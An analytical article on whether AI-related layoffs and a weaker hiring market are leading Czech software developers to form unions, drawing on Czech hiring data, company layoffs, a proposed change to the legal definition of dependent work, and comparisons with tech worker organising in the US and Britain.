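Mews announced its layoffs in July 2026, and its employees announced their union in October. At least six of the ICT Union's other workplace unions date from April 2026 or earlier, so the Mews layoffs can't have caused them. AI could still have been a cause, because people could have worried about it well before the layoffs.

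The ICT Union thought AI was leading Czech programmers to turn to unions. It opened its invitation to a pub in Brno with a question about AI and job security (ICT Union, 2025). It then asked about the cost of living, employers who slowly take away benefits, a world "sliding towards fascism", and finally whether the reader wanted to drink beer and talk about Linux.

This shows that, 17 months before the Mews union appeared, organisers expected AI to attract people. It doesn't show that AI made anyone join, since the same invitation gave several other reasons. Founders at individual firms have mostly given reasons specific to their companies. At SUSE the reason was the planned sale of the company, and at Red Hat it was a lack of transparency. The ICT Union's first campaign was about working from home.

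The Mews union is the clearest case of a Czech union forming after an employer blamed AI for job cuts. But its founders' published aims don't mention AI, and nobody has said how many of its members are programmers.

### Do programmers have reason to worry?

According to the headline of Mareš's article in HN, 32 people now apply for a job that used to attract 13. The headline doesn't specify which firm or firms this refers to, or over what period the number rose.

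The rise from 13 to 32 applicants per job, an increase of almost 150 percent, could have happened without more people looking for work. AI has made it quick to write a tailored CV and covering letter, so each person can apply for more jobs. If 100 people each apply for 13 of 100 open jobs, each job attracts 13 applicants on average. If they each apply for 32, the average rises to 32, although nobody else has lost a job. The figure is good evidence that hiring has become more unpleasant for both sides, but weaker evidence that unemployment has risen.

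Alister's data are more useful because they track people instead of applications. Brejlová's article on hiring and layoffs, *Firmy v Česku už kvůli AI nenabírají, nebo rovnou propouštějí*, includes these data. Alister has a database of about 220,000 people in the Czech technology sector. It takes the roughly 12,000 who left a job in a given year and checks whether a new employer appeared on their profile within three months.

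In 2025, people found a new job that quickly 8 percent less often than in 2018 and 2019. If 75 of every 100 did so before the pandemic, for example, 69 would have in 2025. Brejlová reports that developers now take longer to find work than at any time since 2018. That is a change for people used to choosing between offers, but most of them would still find something. The method is limited because some people are slow to update their profiles, and the 2025 figures can't reflect the layoffs of autumn 2026.

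The same project found that nine out of ten larger Czech technology firms did not expand their development teams in 2025. Just under a third reduced their IT staff, which Alister defines as replacing fewer than 70 percent of the people who left. Markéta Pařízek, who works in human resources at Miton, said there was no big wave of layoffs, but no growth either. Only 14 of the 320 firms had a burst of departures in a single month. Elsewhere, people left voluntarily and the firm didn't replace them.

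In a smaller survey, ASWA, an association of Czech software agencies, asked eleven of its members directly about AI, partly on Lupa's behalf. Some had dismissed people whose work AI had taken over, but these cuts totalled only 13 full-time positions, most of them held by juniors and less experienced developers. Others had deliberately left vacancies unfilled. Eleven agencies can't represent the whole industry, and firms may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. Still, the answers fit the Alister data, in which firms reduce hiring much more often than they carry out mass layoffs.

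Reports from individual workers and firms are gloomier. Brejlová's *Pohledem juniora v IT* collects the experiences of people who sent out dozens of CVs and got a few interviews at most. It also found that some experienced developers were thinking of leaving the field. Sedlák's *Programátorům jsme zakázali psát kód, některé jsme museli propustit* reports that some Czech IT firms have forbidden their programmers to write code themselves and have had to let some of them go. These accounts make the fear understandable, but they can't show how common it is.

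Programmers are also right to think that AI affects them more than it affects most people. *Artificial Intelligence and Labour in Czechia* (2026), a research brief from the Czech National Bank, estimates that AI can support, perform or transform about a quarter of the tasks in Czech employees' occupations. The share is higher in large cities, in industries that work mainly with information, and in better-paid jobs, and programming in Prague generally fits all three. But the estimate includes both tasks that AI makes easier and tasks that it takes over, so it is not a forecast of job losses.

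### Firms that still need people

Some firms are hiring because of AI. FTMO, a Prague company that runs an online platform for simulated trading, plans to open 300 jobs in the Czech Republic over 14 months, 200 of them technical. Its technology chief, Marek Vašíček, told Sedlák in *Firmy v Česku propouští kvůli AI* that FTMO has more ideas than people to build them. He said AI doesn't tell the company what to build or take responsibility for it, so the more FTMO can do with AI, the more good people it needs.

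This is the opposite of Valtr's argument at Mews, although Mews and FTMO both want people who use AI to build a whole feature instead of one part of it. FTMO's announcement also advertises the company to applicants, and its 14-month plan could change. If FTMO keeps to the plan, it alone will add about fifteen times as many technical jobs as the ASWA agencies cut because of AI.

At the same time, some skills are in short supply. Dolejš writes in *AI přepisuje požadavky na dovednosti* that about one percent of workers in OECD countries have advanced AI skills, and that a lack of qualified people is among the main obstacles for companies that want to adopt AI, second only to cost. These figures are for the OECD as a whole, but FTMO's search for AI experts suggests that some Czech firms have the same problem, though a shortage of AI specialists does little to help junior web developers.

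The wider Czech economy also has jobs available. In a survey by the Czech Labour Office, Úřad práce ČR (2026), 36 percent of employers expected to have more staff at the end of the year and 10 percent expected to have fewer. Overall, the surveyed employers planned to add 29,500 people, or 1.5 percent. These figures are probably too optimistic, because answering was voluntary and employers tend not to report planned cuts. They also cover every industry, not just IT. A programmer who had to leave IT could probably find work, but perhaps at half the pay.

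People trying to get into IT are therefore in the most difficulty. They can join the ICT Union, but they can't found a union at a company that hasn't hired them. The founders of workplace unions still have jobs, and the main change for them is that leaving has become riskier. A developer who disliked a reorganisation in 2019 could answer a recruiter's message and leave within a month. If she now expects the search to take longer, staying and trying to improve the company looks more attractive. AI could encourage unions in this indirect way even if it has replaced very few people so far.

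### The layoffs at the end of 2026

The news became worse after HN's November article. In the article dated 7 December, Matějková writes that SAP, Europe's most valuable software company, is about to dismiss at least 10,000 people, roughly 9 percent of its workforce, as it prepares for the era of AI. She also mentions cuts at Microsoft and Oracle, and writes that technology companies are saving money by relying more on cheaper AI and investing less in people.

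The SAP figure is uncertain because it comes from unnamed sources who spoke to Bloomberg, according to e15's *Německý technologický gigant chystá kvůli AI zrušit nejméně deset tisíc pracovních míst*, a report from the Czech news agency ČTK. An SAP spokesman declined to comment on Bloomberg's report and said only that AI was rapidly changing the company's business.

SAP has about 4,000 employees in the Czech Republic. If it cut 9 percent, about 360 people would lose their jobs, many more than the whole Czech staff of SUSE. No one has said the cuts would be spread evenly, so the Czech share could be much smaller or larger. SAP is not on Lupa's list of firms with an ICT Union branch, so it would be a good test of HN's prediction.

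JetBrains, which makes tools for programmers and has Russian founders and its headquarters in Prague, would be another. It is offering staff money to leave, and its chief executive, Kirill Skrygan, says that AI is changing both how people develop software and what customers want. Sedlák writes in *Ruský softwarový fenomén s centrálou v Praze propouští kvůli AI* that such offers typically come before compulsory layoffs.

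AI has hurt demand for JetBrains' products at least as much as it has replaced the company's staff, because programmers who let an AI agent write their code have less need for a traditional code editor. In 2025 the company made its first loss, of hundreds of millions of crowns, although its revenue rose to 16 billion. It is also spending heavily on its own AI models and servers. An employee who loses her job there could reasonably blame AI, even if no AI system takes over her work.

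Matějková's article warns that all these companies are dismissing people in the hope that AI will let a smaller staff do more work, but don't yet know whether it will. If it doesn't, some of them will have to hire again, which would make it easier for programmers to change jobs and might reduce their interest in unions. In the meantime, those who stayed would be doing their former colleagues' work as well as their own, which is a common reason to organise.

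### What helps a union to start

When a company dismisses 15 people in one morning, the remaining employees all have the same questions at once, and it is easy to find three colleagues who want answers. If the same 15 left over a year and were not replaced, each departure would look like a private matter.

Most Czech firms have shrunk by not replacing people who resign, which may be one reason why few of their employees have organised. It also leaves a union with less to do, because the law makes an employer consult the union before a collective dismissal, and leaving a job unfilled isn't a dismissal.

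A sudden wave of departures is rarely enough by itself to produce a union. Alister found 14 larger firms with such a wave in 2025, while the ICT Union announced one new workplace union that year, at DHL ITS. Employees at some of the 14 firms may have joined other unions or started organising later.

Since the August 2026 agreement at Microsoft's Czech subsidiary, organisers can tell programmers that a union won extra severance pay from one of the best-known employers in the industry. Previously, they could cite only programmers' legal rights and one agreement at a language-services company. Employees of Mews and Pipedrive announced their unions within three months of the Microsoft deal, so it may have encouraged them. However, both firms had also just had layoffs, and it is impossible to tell from the dates which mattered more.

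Barbora Müllerová, who chairs the ICT Union, is quoted in Domácí Politika as saying that the bargaining position of individual IT workers against their employers has been getting worse for a long time. The labour-market figures for 2025 mostly support this. Programmers have much less need of a union when their employers believe they could easily leave. Müllerová advises IT workers to join the union at their workplace, or to found one if there isn't one.

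### What holds unions back

High pay is the obstacle to unionizing that people usually mention first, and it is why HN's headline is surprising. It makes a negotiated raise less important, but it also makes losing a job more expensive, because unemployment benefit replaces only a small part of a programmer's salary. When a new job is easy to find, the first effect matters more. When it isn't, well-paid people have a strong interest in the severance pay and notice that unions bargain over, even if they aren't panicking.

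Generous employers can also offer severance above the legal minimum without a union. Lupa's sources say that JetBrains is paying employees who leave voluntarily six months' salary, and longer-serving employees up to a year's salary. An employee offered at least twice the legal minimum may see little point in paying union fees, though JetBrains has not promised to be as generous next time.

Remote work makes the first steps of founding a union harder, because a developer who works from home may not have met anyone on her team. The easiest way to reach them is through the company's chat system, but she may have good reason not to discuss a union there.

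The industry has no habit of organising either, so a programmer is unlikely to have a friend or former colleague who has done it. This obstacle should shrink as more unions form, because people who leave Microsoft or SUSE take that experience to their next employer.

Frequent job changes hurt small unions most. If a union has five members on the payroll and three of them leave, it falls below the three it needs to act at the employer. The hiring freeze may help by keeping people in their jobs longer, which gives them more time to build a union and a better chance of still being there when it signs an agreement.

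### Contractors and the definition of dependent work

The large number of contractors may be the hardest obstacle for unions to overcome, and a government bill could make it bigger. Working on a trade licence instead of an employment contract has long been common in Czech IT. Contractors don't count towards a workplace union's minimum membership, and its collective agreement doesn't cover them. A company can also stop working with them without the consultation, notice or severance pay that the Labour Code gives employees.

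Under Czech law, the two sides can't choose freely between these arrangements. Anyone who does "dependent work", meaning work in a subordinate position under an employer's direction, is supposed to have an employment contract. Companies that disguise such a job as self-employment, a practice Czechs call the *švarcsystém*, risk a fine.

The bill would change what counts as subordination. It is part of a law on platform work, such as food delivery and taxi services arranged through an app. The labour ministry under Aleš Juchelka prepared the law, and the government approved it around the start of September 2026. Under the new wording, a worker is subordinate only if the employer does all four of these things: organises the work, supervises it, gives instructions about it and sets the working hours.

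Müllerová objects to that last requirement. She argues that a company would only have to disguise one of the conditions skilfully for the worker to lose the protection of the Labour Code while remaining just as dependent.

Software development shows why this worries the ICT Union. Suppose a programmer invoices a single company every month. A team leader there gives her tasks, tells her how to do them and checks her code, but she can work at any time of day. If the company doesn't set her hours, it could argue that one condition isn't met and that she runs her own business. Couriers often have to work at mealtimes, but flexible hours are normal in IT, so IT work could fail the test on paper unusually easily.

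The ministry disagrees. It says that essentially the same people would count as employees, and that the bill only corrects courts that have interpreted dependent work too broadly. A court could indeed decide that a deadline and a daily team meeting amount to setting someone's hours. But the ministry's two claims are hard to reconcile, because if the bill corrects the courts, some people they now treat as employees would presumably lose that status.

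Müllerová says the ICT Union is "unequivocally against" loosening the definition. She warns that applicants for IT jobs may soon be told that they can work as contractors or not at all. Companies would be in a stronger position to propose invoicing where employment had been normal, or where they had feared a penalty. Some of the union's members are contractors who like the arrangement and the lower taxes, but she is objecting on behalf of people who would have no choice.

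The effect on unions could be large. If a company with 100 developers on employment contracts moved 60 of them to invoicing, its collective agreement would cover 40 developers instead of 100, and a strike vote or a consultation on redundancies would leave out most of the team.

In late September the bill was waiting for the Chamber of Deputies. There was pressure to pass it quickly because the Czech Republic had to have a law on platform work in force by 2 December or risk EU sanctions. SPD, a smaller party in the governing coalition, had doubts, and the leader of its deputies, Radim Fiala, wanted to limit the looser rules to the smallest firms. The ČMKOS confederation, which opposed the bill, estimated that the shift from employment to self-employment could cost public budgets as much as 120 billion crowns a year. That figure depends on how many employers would take advantage of the change.

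### Are technology workers organising abroad?

AI has led to much protest among technology workers in the United States, but the best-known examples from 2026 are not new unions. *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley’s AI Push* (Bansal, 2026) reports that more than 600 people laid off by Oracle signed a letter in April asking the company for better terms. In May, Meta employees started a petition against a programme that collects data on their computer use to train AI models. More than 1,600 signed it.

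The Oracle letter is closest to the Czech cases because it was about layoffs. But people who have already lost their jobs can only make requests. Employees at Microsoft's Czech subsidiary had a union that was already negotiating when their layoffs came, and they got more money.

In Britain, employees of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, voted in May to unionise because they wanted to stop the company from providing AI for military use. They were not reacting to layoffs. Well-paid AI workers can evidently want a union for reasons unrelated to their own job security.

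Existing American unions have found AI a useful subject for bargaining. Jon Schleuss, president of the NewsGuild-CWA, which represents journalists, told Axios in *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026) that the only meaningful limits on AI at work come from negotiations between unions and employers. Schleuss has an interest in saying so, but Congress has passed little that would contradict this claim. Nearly 90 percent of American workers, about 130 million people, have no union to negotiate for them.

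The law probably explains part of the difference. An American union generally needs the support of a majority in a group of employees before the employer has to bargain with it, and companies often campaign against it before the vote. In the Czech Republic, three employees are enough, so programmers there can form a union at a stage when Americans would still be collecting signatures. A new Czech union is therefore weaker evidence of how the staff as a whole feel than a successful American vote.
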